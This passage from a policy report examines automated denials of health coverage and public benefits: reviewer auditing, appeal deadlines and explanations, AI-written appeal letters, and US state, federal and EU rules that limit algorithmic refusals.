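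Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better after first making a preliminary decision. A more recent trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), found no clear benefit from this order. It assigned 70 US doctors to consult a customized GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of a case. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75%.

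The model's second opinion may not have been independent. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the model considered the doctor's answer, although they had told it to analyze the case on its own first. An insurer using this design should therefore withhold the reviewer's answer from the model until both have finished.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered before seeing the AI's answer, yet many abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to support the AI. Recording the first answer is still useful because it lets an auditor count how often the software changed a reviewer's mind and how often the change was right.

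An insurer can test whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing in files that independent experts have already judged, including some with a wrong recommendation to deny. Other test files should have a correct recommendation to deny, or a reviewer who overturns every recommended denial will get a perfect score. The test files should resemble real work, because a separate attention check may not predict accuracy. In the food aid experiment, 37% of caseworkers failed such a check, but their accuracy on the questions was not significantly different from that of caseworkers who passed.

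If 2% of files are tests, a doctor who reviews 200 files a week will see four tests a week, or about 50 in three months. Suppose all 50 carry a wrong recommendation to deny and the doctor catches 40. The doctor's true detection rate is then probably within about 11 percentage points of 80%. That is too imprecise for ranking good reviewers, but it is enough to identify a doctor who signs denials in batches without opening the files, since that doctor would miss all 50.

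## Notices, explanations and appeals

If the reviewer misses a mistake, the person who was refused has to find and prove it. In June 2020, San Diego County notified a part-time Target employee that his benefits from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP food aid, would end on July 31 because his monthly gross income exceeded the maximum for one person. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reproduces the record of his appeal.

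On July 6 he asked for a hearing, and he had it by phone on September 16. He agreed with the county about his wages and unemployment pay, but said someone had told him that the unemployment pay would not count as income. Under the rules it counted, so he lost. If the county had listed both amounts and said that both counted, he would have known at once what the disagreement was about.

### From notice to court

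His appeal went straight to a state hearing. Patients usually have to ask the insurer to reconsider first, which is called an internal appeal. If the insurer upholds the denial, an outside reviewer may examine it in an external review. The usual deadlines are:

| | Private plan | Medicare Advantage | SNAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First appeal** | To the insurer, within 180 days | To the insurer, within 65 days | To a state hearing, within 90 days |
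| **Time to decide it** | 30 days before treatment, 60 days for a bill, 72 hours if urgent | 30 days before treatment, 60 days for a bill, 72 hours if urgent | 60 days |
| **Outside review** | On request within four months; decision within 45 days | Automatic if the insurer upholds the denial | None beyond the hearing |
| **Last stage** | Court | Federal administrative judge, appeals council, then court if enough money is at stake | State court |

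When a Medicare Advantage insurer stops paying for a nursing-facility stay, the patient may get only two days' notice and has until noon on the day before payment ends to appeal.

A private insurer must accept an external reviewer's decision. In one analysis, independent reviewers overturned between 30% and 78% of the denials they reviewed, according to KFF Health News' *AI Streamlines Prior Authorizations And Billing But Raises Costs*. But federal rules limit external review to denials based on medical necessity, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network bills in HealthCare.gov plans in 2024. Another 25% of the reasons were administrative and 36% were "other".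 Patients refused for those reasons may not be able to get an external review.

### Who bears the cost of waiting

The San Diego man kept his food aid while he waited because he had asked for a hearing before the cut took effect. This gave him more than six extra weeks of benefits, although he acknowledged that he might have to repay them. SNAP recipients have 90 days to request a hearing, but they often have only about ten days to do so if they want to keep their benefits while they wait.

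Someone whose first application fails has no benefits to continue during an appeal. Similarly, a private plan must generally keep paying for a course of treatment it has already approved until it decides the internal appeal, but a patient seeking a new treatment has to wait or pay for it. A Medicare Advantage patient who stays in a nursing facility after payment ends, and then loses the appeal, can have to pay for the extra days.

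If benefits continue during an appeal, the operator has a reason to decide quickly because delay costs it money, whereas delay saves it money if benefits stop. Continuing benefits also means paying some people who do not qualify, and the prospect of repayment may deter people with valid claims from asking for benefits to continue.

Delay can also keep patients from pursuing an appeal over a bill for care they have already received. Some patients told the Commonwealth Fund that their doctor's office or hospital had threatened to send the bill to a debt collector while they waited for the insurer. Oscar, a man in his 30s who worried about his credit, paid for his lab tests instead of appealing.

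### What a usable explanation contains

An explanation is useful to the person refused if it enables them to correct an error, supply missing evidence or decide that an appeal is hopeless. Here are three explanations that the Ohio woman from the first section might receive if her file lacked a record of physical therapy:

| Kind of explanation | Invented example | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
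| Reason code | "Insufficient documentation" | Guess which document is missing |
| Account of the model's inputs | "Earlier injections raised the risk score by 12 points, and the clinic's past denials raised it by 9" | Very little, since she can change neither |
| Unmet criterion and the evidence for it | "The file does not show that gentler care failed. A physical therapist's discharge note would show this" | Ask the other clinic for the note |

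The account of the model's inputs may be accurate and still give no valid reason for refusing her, because the clinic's past denials are not among Medicare's criteria. The same account would be valuable to an auditor because it shows that the software relied on something outside those criteria. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla argue that most research on explainable AI is meant to describe a model faithfully or help users understand it, whereas an appeal needs a justification that someone can trace to the law.

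According to IntuitionLabs, an AI company, a federal rule has required many plans since 2026 to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization for anything other than drugs. Patients who need more information can usually request their claim file, which holds the records the insurer used. According to ProPublica's *Claim File Helper*, a free tool that writes the request, the file can include internal messages, case notes and recordings of phone calls. Some patients won their appeals after recordings showed that the insurer's staff had introduced errors. The insurer should answer the request within 30 days, a long wait for someone who needs treatment now.

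### A structured record for Medicare denials

Bair proposed in June 2026 that CMS require what he calls a "denial trace" for every refusal in the WISeR pilot. It would have seven parts, filled in here for the Ohio woman:

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Coverage policy and criterion | Regional Medicare policy on epidural steroid injections: gentler care did not work |
| Exact element not met | No evidence that gentler care failed |
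| Missing data or document | Physical therapy notes |
| Examples of acceptable evidence | A therapist's discharge note, or a doctor's note that she could not tolerate exercise |
| Type of refusal | Missing documentation, rather than medical necessity or a required sequence of treatments |
| Exceptions for this patient | None identified in the file |
| Clinician's attestation | Name of the reviewer, who confirms having reviewed the case |

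The type of refusal matters because some insurers require patients to try a cheaper treatment first. If a vendor adds such a requirement without support in Medicare's criteria, the requirement would have to appear in the record. The exceptions cover patients for whom the cheaper treatment is unsafe, has already failed or is unlikely to work, and patients already doing well on their current treatment.

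CMS already scores vendors partly on how clear their explanations are, and adjusts their pay based on those scores. With structured records, outsiders could check that clarity and count how often missing documents or "try first" rules led to refusals in different groups of patients. A simple program could also have stopped the blank letters that Virtix sent in Washington.

The attestation has a separate purpose, which is to show who is responsible for the decision. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that outsiders need to know this as well as understand the reasons for an official decision. But a signature would not prove careful review, as Cigna's batch-signed denials showed.

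### Checking explanations against food aid rules

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a program to test whether an agency's stated reason fits the law. OpenAI's o1 language model first translates each CalFresh rule into a logical statement and attaches the citation. For example, one rule is that a household is ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The model then translates the reason in the notice the same way, and the program adds the facts from the hearing record.

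A solver then tests whether these statements can all be true together. In the San Diego case they can, because the man's income of $2,678 was above the limit of $2,082. If the researchers change the outcome to "eligible" but keep the reason, the statements contradict each other, and the solver lists a small set of rules involved in the conflict.

The researchers took 50 decisions from California's public register of hearings, ten in each of five areas of the rules. They ran each one in its original form and again with the outcome reversed.

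| Area | Correct verdicts | Score for finding the right rule (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

The last column shows the F1 score, which falls if the program misses the right rule or adds wrong ones. A program that always named the right rule along with two wrong ones would score 0.5, close to the result for income. A lawyer could still use that short list, but an applicant might not know which rule to contest.

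The near-perfect verdicts come from an easy test. The researchers created contradictions that agencies rarely produce, such as approving someone because their income is too high. They treated every original notice as coherent, so the test did not measure how well the program finds faulty notices in practice. Real errors are more often a wrong pay figure or an overlooked exemption, like the disabilities that TennCare's system missed. A notice with a wrong figure will pass if the same figure is in the case file.

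Passing the check therefore means only that the reason fits the encoded rules and recorded facts. Some rules also require discretion that logic cannot capture. Within those limits, an agency could run the check before sending notices and hold back any that contradict the law, whether software or a caseworker made the decision.

### Why few people appeal

The Commonwealth Fund, a US health policy foundation, surveyed working-age adults between July and October 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Of the 4,589 who had private insurance, 21% said in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. Thirteen percent reported a denial before treatment and 8% reported one afterwards.

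Only about half of the people who received a denial appealed it. Many of the others thought appealing would make no difference, doubted they had the right to appeal or did not know whom to contact. In an earlier survey that KFF cites, 40% of insured people believed they could legally appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

When people appealed a denial of prior authorization, the insurer approved the recommended care for 30%, approved different care for 25%, and upheld the denial for a third. Nearly 80% of those who had received a decision had waited at least two weeks for it. Among people refused before treatment, 41% said their care was delayed and 28% said their health problem got worse.

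Insurers' records show far fewer appeals than the survey does. According to KFF, HealthCare.gov plans denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed about 263,000 of them, or 0.3%. Only about 5,900 appeals went to external review. The insurers' figures and the survey's can both be right because they measure different things.

The survey counts people who remember a denial, while the records count denied bills. Suppose an insurer refuses ten of a family's bills in a year. The clinic corrects coding errors on nine of them without telling the family, and the mother contests the tenth. She would say in the survey that she appealed, but the insurer would record one appeal for ten denials, a rate of 10%. If she only phoned to complain, the insurer might not record an appeal at all.

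People also use the word "appeal" loosely. One man in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups planned to appeal by having his physical therapist resubmit the request, which an insurer might log as a new request rather than an appeal. The federal figures also leave out prior authorization, and patients may try harder to overturn a denial when they have not yet had the treatment.

Response rates in the Commonwealth Fund's *New Survey* (2026) were low, ranging from 1.5% to 14.4% depending on how the researchers contacted people, and those with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer. The margin of error is 1.7 percentage points for all privately insured adults, but roughly four points for the smaller group who had a denial.

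### AI-written appeals

Several services now use language models to help patients with appeal paperwork. GetMyYes translates denial letters into plain English for free and charges $5 to $20 for an appeal packet that patients send themselves, according to its *Health insurance appeal help, step by step*. Claimable charges about $50 to write and file an appeal. It sends the letter to the insurer's appeals department and sometimes also to executives, politicians and journalists, according to Awesome Capital's *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026). PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, charges nothing and sends copies of appeals to state insurance regulators.

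AI appeal tools can draw on more material than most patients could find. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, describes an insurer that denies an MRI because it requires an X-ray first. If a California regulator has already overturned such a denial, the software can reuse the regulator's reasoning in the new appeal.

Evidence on how well AI tools for appealing denials work comes mostly from the companies that make them. Claimable's founder, Warris Bokhari, has put its success rate at 75%, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*, and at more than 85%, according to IBTimes UK's *Claimable*. IntuitionLabs advises readers to treat such figures as marketing.

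Companies' success rates for AI-written appeals, even if accurate, do not show how much the AI contributed. Insurers reverse about a third of appealed denials in HealthCare.gov plans and about 80% in Medicare Advantage, so a company's success rate depends heavily on which cases it accepts. People who pay for an appeal may have unusually strong claims, and insurers may respond more to the fact that a regulator or journalist was sent a copy than to the argument. A fair test would randomly assign similar patients to an AI-written appeal or an ordinary template and compare the results.

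Researchers have tested the writing itself, though in first requests for approval rather than appeals. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had three models write letters for 45 fictional patients. All three scored above 97% on a checklist covering clinical accuracy, the medical argument and the letter's structure, but they often left out details that insurers need to process a request:

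| Detail included (of 45 letters) | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Length of approval requested | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Place of treatment | 0 | 12 | 7 |

Awan and Raza found no invented medical facts, but they examined only five letters in detail, and the prompts supplied every fact the models needed. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (2026), Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues found more mistakes in 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote for kidney patients. The reasoning was strong in 26, but six had a wrong or contradictory diagnosis code. One letter cited a trial of an anemia drug to support a phosphate-lowering drug.

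A wrong code can do more harm than a weak argument, because an insurer's software could flag a mismatch with the patient's test results and cause a new denial. Several letters put patients in a later stage of kidney disease than their test results supported. Neither study measured how many requests insurers approved, and newer models may make fewer of these errors.

The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) notes that some reviewers barely consider appeal letters, so better letters may make little difference. It suggests that a model could instead predict which denials deserve reversal, so that regulators could handle the worst cases first.

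AI can remove two common obstacles to an appeal by explaining a confusing letter and reducing the work of answering it. It cannot obtain a note from another clinic or help someone who never learns that an appeal is possible. AI appeal services focus on health insurance, so they offer little to a person who has lost food aid. Some patients may do better with one of the consumer assistance programs in 31 states, whose staff help people resolve disputes with insurers. Connecticut's program recovered $4.3 million for patients in 2021, according to the Commonwealth Fund, but federal grants for these programs have ended.

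Claimable has also begun negotiating with drugmakers and hospital systems to file appeals on patients' behalf, PYMNTS reports. Such deals could pay for appeals that patients cannot afford, but a drugmaker profits when an insurer covers its product, even if a cheaper one would work.

Bryan Kopsick, 30, had controlled his Crohn's disease with the drug Remicade since he was 12. When his insurance changed in January 2026, UnitedHealthcare wanted him to try cheaper alternatives, according to Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026). Remicade costs tens of thousands of dollars a year, so the insurer had a reason to ask, but Kopsick had a strong reason to stay on a treatment that worked.

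### Automation on both sides

In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, brought together leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies to discuss how doctors' offices and insurers use AI. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) concludes that AI may lower each organization's cost of handling a prior authorization but has not reduced the total cost to the health system.

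Each submission costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, or about $70 together. If automation cut this to $30 but the two sides exchanged three submissions per request instead of one, the total would rise to $90. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems multiply the messages about a single request. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing," one healthcare provider said.

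These reports come from a private workshop, so they do not establish how common the problem is. If AI leads more people to contest wrongful denials, insurers will handle more appeals, but some patients will get care they were entitled to, so higher volume is not always wasteful. The extra approvals would increase spending, which PHTI lists as a risk.

The opposing view is that shared criteria and data could prevent many disputes. If a doctor's software can read the insurer's policy during the visit, it can catch a missing document. It could also show a doctor who wants 18 sessions of physical therapy that the insurer will approve 12 immediately, and what evidence the other six require.

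In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, the drug-benefit company Optum Rx reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals, according to PHTI. By January 2027, a federal rule will require Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans to let doctors' software look up the plans' requirements and receive decisions electronically. More than 50 insurers have pledged to answer at least 80% of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027.

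This should help most with requests that meet the criteria but lack a document or contain a clerical error. It will help less where insurers apply different criteria. Four large US insurers together require prior authorization for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. The federal standards cover how insurers exchange information, not what they count as medically necessary, so the doctor and insurer could have the same data and still disagree about the last six therapy sessions.

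Some workshop participants suggested replacing prior authorization altogether. Doctors could accept a lower payment in return for skipping the review, or insurers could check care after patients receive it. Checking afterward would spare patients the wait for approval but could leave them with a bill, as happened to Nick van Terheyden after his blood test.

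## Rules that limit automated denials in the United States and Europe

An appeal corrects one denial at a time, after the harm has begun. Legislators and regulators have also tried to prevent wrongful denials. Depending on the rule, operators must have a person make the decision, consider the individual case, disclose their software, explain refusals, test their systems or open them to inspection. In the United States, the rules that protect a patient depend on who pays for the care.

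| Coverage | Main rules on denials | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A 2023 federal rule and 2024 guidance | CMS |
| Medicaid plans | Federal managed care rules and each state's contracts | CMS and the states |
| A policy that a person or employer buys from an insurer | State insurance law, on top of federal minimum standards | Mainly state insurance regulators |
| A plan that an employer funds itself | The federal law ERISA | US Department of Labor |

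### Why many workers fall outside state protection

In a self-funded plan, the employer pays its workers' medical bills with its own money and usually hires an insurer to process the claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) exempts these plans from most state insurance laws. KFF expects that ERISA would also exempt them from state laws on the use of AI in claims review.

Texas's limits on automated denials apply to policies that employers buy from insurers, but not to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with job-based insurance. Two people in Dallas with the same illness and cards from the same insurer could therefore have different rights if one works for a small firm that bought a policy and the other works for a large company that funds its own plan.

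ERISA requires a "full and fair review" of claims, but the Labor Department has not explained what the phrase means when software is involved. The department's existing rules require a plan to consult a health professional when a member appeals a denial on medical grounds, but not before the first denial.

The department has acted against automated denials at least once. It accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without considering whether each patient needed the care, and the company settled by setting up a fund for people whose claims it had wrongly denied. According to KFF, the allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

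Voluntary promises by insurers could cover workers whom state law cannot protect. In 2025, many insurers pledged that medical professionals would review denials involving clinical questions. Less than a year later, some chose not to sign the updated pledge (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*).

### A person must make the decision

The most common rule requires a qualified person to make or approve a denial. Medicare Advantage plans must have a health professional with relevant expertise review any denial based on medical necessity. Medicaid's managed care rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to decide, but they do not mention automation. States can add requirements, such as disclosure of AI use, to their contracts with Medicaid plans. The commission that advises Congress on Medicaid has drafted recommendations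 on the subject.

State laws for private insurance differ more in their wording, as four examples show.

| State | Who may deny care on medical grounds | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed physician or another qualified professional; software may not deny, delay or change care | Insurers must use the patient's own circumstances and periodically check the tool's accuracy |
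| Illinois | A "clinical peer", meaning a professional in the same or a similar specialty as those who usually treat the condition | A clinical peer must also review appeals |
| Texas | A person; software may not make the denial even in part | The insurance commissioner may inspect the system at any time |
| Utah, from January 2027 | A health professional using independent medical judgment | Insurers must disclose their use of AI and publish approval and denial statistics |

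California's law took effect in January 2025, and other states soon passed their own. KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026). By summer the number was about 14, based on the laws listed in RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

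The count depends on the definition, and this one includes laws about "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a bill as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. RISE Health also lists Connecticut, but Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows that the Connecticut bills it followed failed in 2025. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that the state set rules for its own employees' health plans in September 2026, and that its comptroller urged legislators to extend them to every plan the state regulates. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) gives a larger figure of 33 laws in 22 states in the first seven months of 2026, but that figure covers all kinds of AI in healthcare, including therapy chatbots.

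These laws generally let insurers automate approvals, so patients can still get fast approvals. Georgia's law, which takes effect in January 2027, explicitly allows the use of AI in decisions as long as a licensed professional reviews and approves each denial (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*).

The main limit of these laws is that almost all of them concern medical necessity. An insurer may be able to deny a request without a clinician if the plan excludes the service or a form is incomplete. Medical necessity makes up only a small share of the reasons HealthCare.gov plans give for denying claims. It is probably a more common reason in prior authorization, but many denials still seem to fall outside the strictest part of these laws.

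### The decision must fit the patient

CMS's 2023 rule, in force since January 2024, generally requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. A plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence. It must also judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In 2019, one insurer refused a patient a walker because the patient already had a cane, a decision that would be hard to defend under the current rule.

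In February 2024 CMS explained how its coverage rules apply to software. A plan may use a program to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it may not stop paying just because the predicted date has arrived. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the coverage criteria. The guidance also prohibits plans from letting a program change those criteria over time, which matters for models that learn from new data.

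The guidance addresses the practice that critics of nH Predict describe. But there is little sign that the new rules quickly reduced denials. In June 2024, five months after the rule took effect, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing-facility care was almost the same as in 2022. This comparison covers admissions in a single month, so it cannot show whether the company changed how it ends payment during a stay.

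In 2024, CMS proposed further rules on bias in these plans' AI, but it did not adopt them. RISE Health writes that states saw this as a chance to set their own rules. According to Silverboard and colleagues, Alabama's law, in force since October 2026, requires insurers to certify every year that their AI does not rely on group data, does not discriminate and is checked for accuracy.

CMS's guidance allows a plan to use a model's forecast but prohibits it from treating the forecast as proof. This is more workable than a strict ban on group data, which would rule out most statistical models because they make predictions about one patient by comparing her with others. If a model predicts 17 days of care and the therapist's notes show that the patient still cannot climb the stairs to her home, the plan has to base its decision on the notes.

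### Disclosure, reasons and public figures

Many insurers began giving specific reasons for denials and publishing statistics in 2026 because of a federal rule on prior authorization that CMS issued in January 2024. The rule also requires Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard requests within seven days. Medicare Advantage plans previously had 14 days to answer standard requests.

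The requirement to give a specific reason for a denial applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a plan cannot avoid it by calling its software something other than AI. A plan can still meet the requirement with a false reason, such as "No record of physical therapy" when the record is on page 40 of the file. The rule also does not require plans to disclose that they used AI.

Some states require or will require insurers to disclose their use of AI. Since June 2026, Maryland has required insurers to report every quarter how many denials they issued, for which types of service, and whether they used AI or other software in making them. The insurance commissioner may investigate a sharp rise in denials. Washington requires insurers to report how many prior authorization requests they denied with the help of AI. Utah's law will require insurers to tell the state, doctors and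 patients that they use AI.

Disclosure to patients is the weakest of these measures, because a patient who learns that "AI assisted in this review" still does not know what the program got wrong. A regulator with several years of Maryland's reports could notice if denials of one service doubled after an insurer installed a new tool, and then ask for the files.

### Testing and inspection

Most state laws leave testing to insurers. California requires insurers to review and revise their tools periodically to maximize accuracy, but an insurer that measures accuracy against its own past denials could comply while repeating old mistakes. An inspector with access to the files might discover this, so Texas's power to audit a system at any time may be more useful than its ban on automated denials.

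By early April 2026, at least 25 states had issued general guidance on insurers' use of AI, based on a 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The bulletin tells insurers to keep written policies on AI and to control its risks. It also says regulators may ask about the design, testing and results of an insurer's AI systems, including those bought from vendors.

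Regulators have yet to show how they will use these powers. Neither KFF's May 2026 review of the state laws nor RISE Health's summary reports a penalty against an insurer for breaking them. Several of the laws are new, and some do not take effect until 2027 or 2028.

Public benefits have less specific protection. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and provide for human oversight and appeals. This includes AI used as the principal basis for decisions about access to government benefits. But the memorandum does not bind the state agencies that run Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment insurance. People denied benefits by these agencies mostly rely on older rights to notice and a hearing, as the plaintiffs in Tennessee and Missouri did.

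### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI and has tried repeatedly to override, or preempt, state laws. Its allies in Congress first proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1, according to the Center for American Progress, to remove the ban from a budget bill. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) analyzes that decision.

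In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* points out that an executive order cannot itself cancel a state law.

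The Commerce Department missed its deadline and had still not published its evaluation by summer, according to Manatt Health. Even so, Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills partly because they feared losing the broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

The main legal test of such rules was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which would have required companies to guard against discrimination in important automated decisions, including those about healthcare. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. A court paused enforcement, and in May the state replaced the act with a narrower one before any judge had decided whether the original was constitutional.

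The new version of Colorado's AI law drops the duty to assess a system's impact and largely exempts organizations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. But the state also passed a separate law on insurers' use of AI. From January 2027, a qualified professional must review any denial based on medical necessity, and insurers must audit their tools for accuracy.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

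Only Congress can settle the matter with a general rule, and as of early December 2026 it has not passed one. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate companies that use AI. An insurer that uses a model to review claims would normally count as a user, so most of the state insurance laws would probably survive. However, an insurer that builds its own model might argue that it is also a developer.

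Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in a House that Democrats control.

KFF notes that a national standard would be simpler for the public to understand, and an insurer working in 14 states would no longer need 14 sets of disclosures. It could also cover the self-funded plans that states cannot regulate, but if it were weak, it would remove state protections and put little in their place.

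### Europe's limit on automated decisions

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies across industries. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. A refusal of benefits or health coverage would normally have such an effect.

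The right has three exceptions. An organization may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a national or EU law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Decisions that use health data must meet a further condition, usually explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

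Germany's data protection law uses these exceptions to let insurers automate decisions that grant what the customer asked for. A private health insurer may also apply binding fee schedules automatically, but if it refuses any part of a claim, the customer can have a person review it.

The word "solely" left an obvious loophole in Article 22, which the EU's Court of Justice partly closed in December 2023. The case began when a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrets, and said the bank had made the decision.

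The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA denied making any decision. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose forecast leads an insurer to end a patient's care.

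The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what the person is entitled to know. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the customer can understand. Telling the customer how different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not.

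For example, a benefit agency might tell an applicant that the program rejected her application because it counted €1,400 of monthly income, and that it would have approved her at €1,150. If €300 of that income was a one-time payment, she would know to contest its inclusion. A company that objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

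### The AI Act

The GDPR mostly gives rights to the person affected. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on the companies that build and use certain "high-risk" systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Four of its categories concern access decisions in healthcare and public services:

- systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them
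- systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in health and life insurance
- systems that rank emergency calls or decide which ambulances to send first
- systems that triage patients in emergency care

The first category also covers organizations that act on an authority's behalf. Nowak notes that it would not cover a charity using software on its own caseload. The same limit applies to private insurers. The insurance category mentions risk assessment and pricing but not claims, so a private insurer's program for refusing treatment may not be high-risk under the Act. The Act could then impose stricter duties on software that sets a customer's premium than on a US-style tool that refuses the customer's surgery. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

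Developers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, use suitable data, test for accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Operators must assign that oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output.

Public bodies, private companies providing public services, and insurers that use AI for pricing must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They have to identify the groups it may affect, the likely harms, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong. In the Dutch childcare affair, such an assessment should have led officials to ask why the model used citizenship as an input.

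Anyone seriously affected by such a decision has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated.

Most of these protections do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed the duties for these categories to December 2, 2027. The postponement did not directly cover the right to an explanation, but that right depends on the postponed rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it sooner. Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make older systems comply by August 2030.

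The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. An averaging program like Australia's Robodebt would therefore probably not be covered, even though Robodebt caused more harm than many learned models. The GDPR has no such exclusion.

### When the reviewer almost always agrees

Many of the US laws bar insurers from relying "solely" on AI. Nebraska's, for example, prohibits decisions based solely on an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm", according to Mondaq. Cigna's PxDx program is a useful test of this wording because doctors signed its denials in batches. However, PxDx checks bills after treatment, and some of the laws cover only prior authorization.

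Nebraska's law might not cover PxDx, since Cigna says the program uses no AI. California's law is broader because it covers any algorithm or software tool. But even under a broad definition, an insurer could point to a doctor's signature to argue that software was not the only basis for a denial.

The table shows how the main types of rule apply to two invented insurers. At the first, doctors sign the denials that software recommends without opening the files. At the second, doctors read every file and still agree with the software 99% of the time.

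| Rule | Doctors sign without reading | Doctors read and agree 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Software may not be the sole basis | Insurer can argue that it complies | Complies |
| Only a clinician may deny | Complies on paper | Complies |
| The decision must reflect the patient's circumstances | Breaks the rule if the software saw only codes | Complies |
| The clinician must use independent judgment | Breaks the rule | Complies if the judgment is real |
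| GDPR Article 22 | Counts as automated | Uncertain after the SCHUFA ruling |

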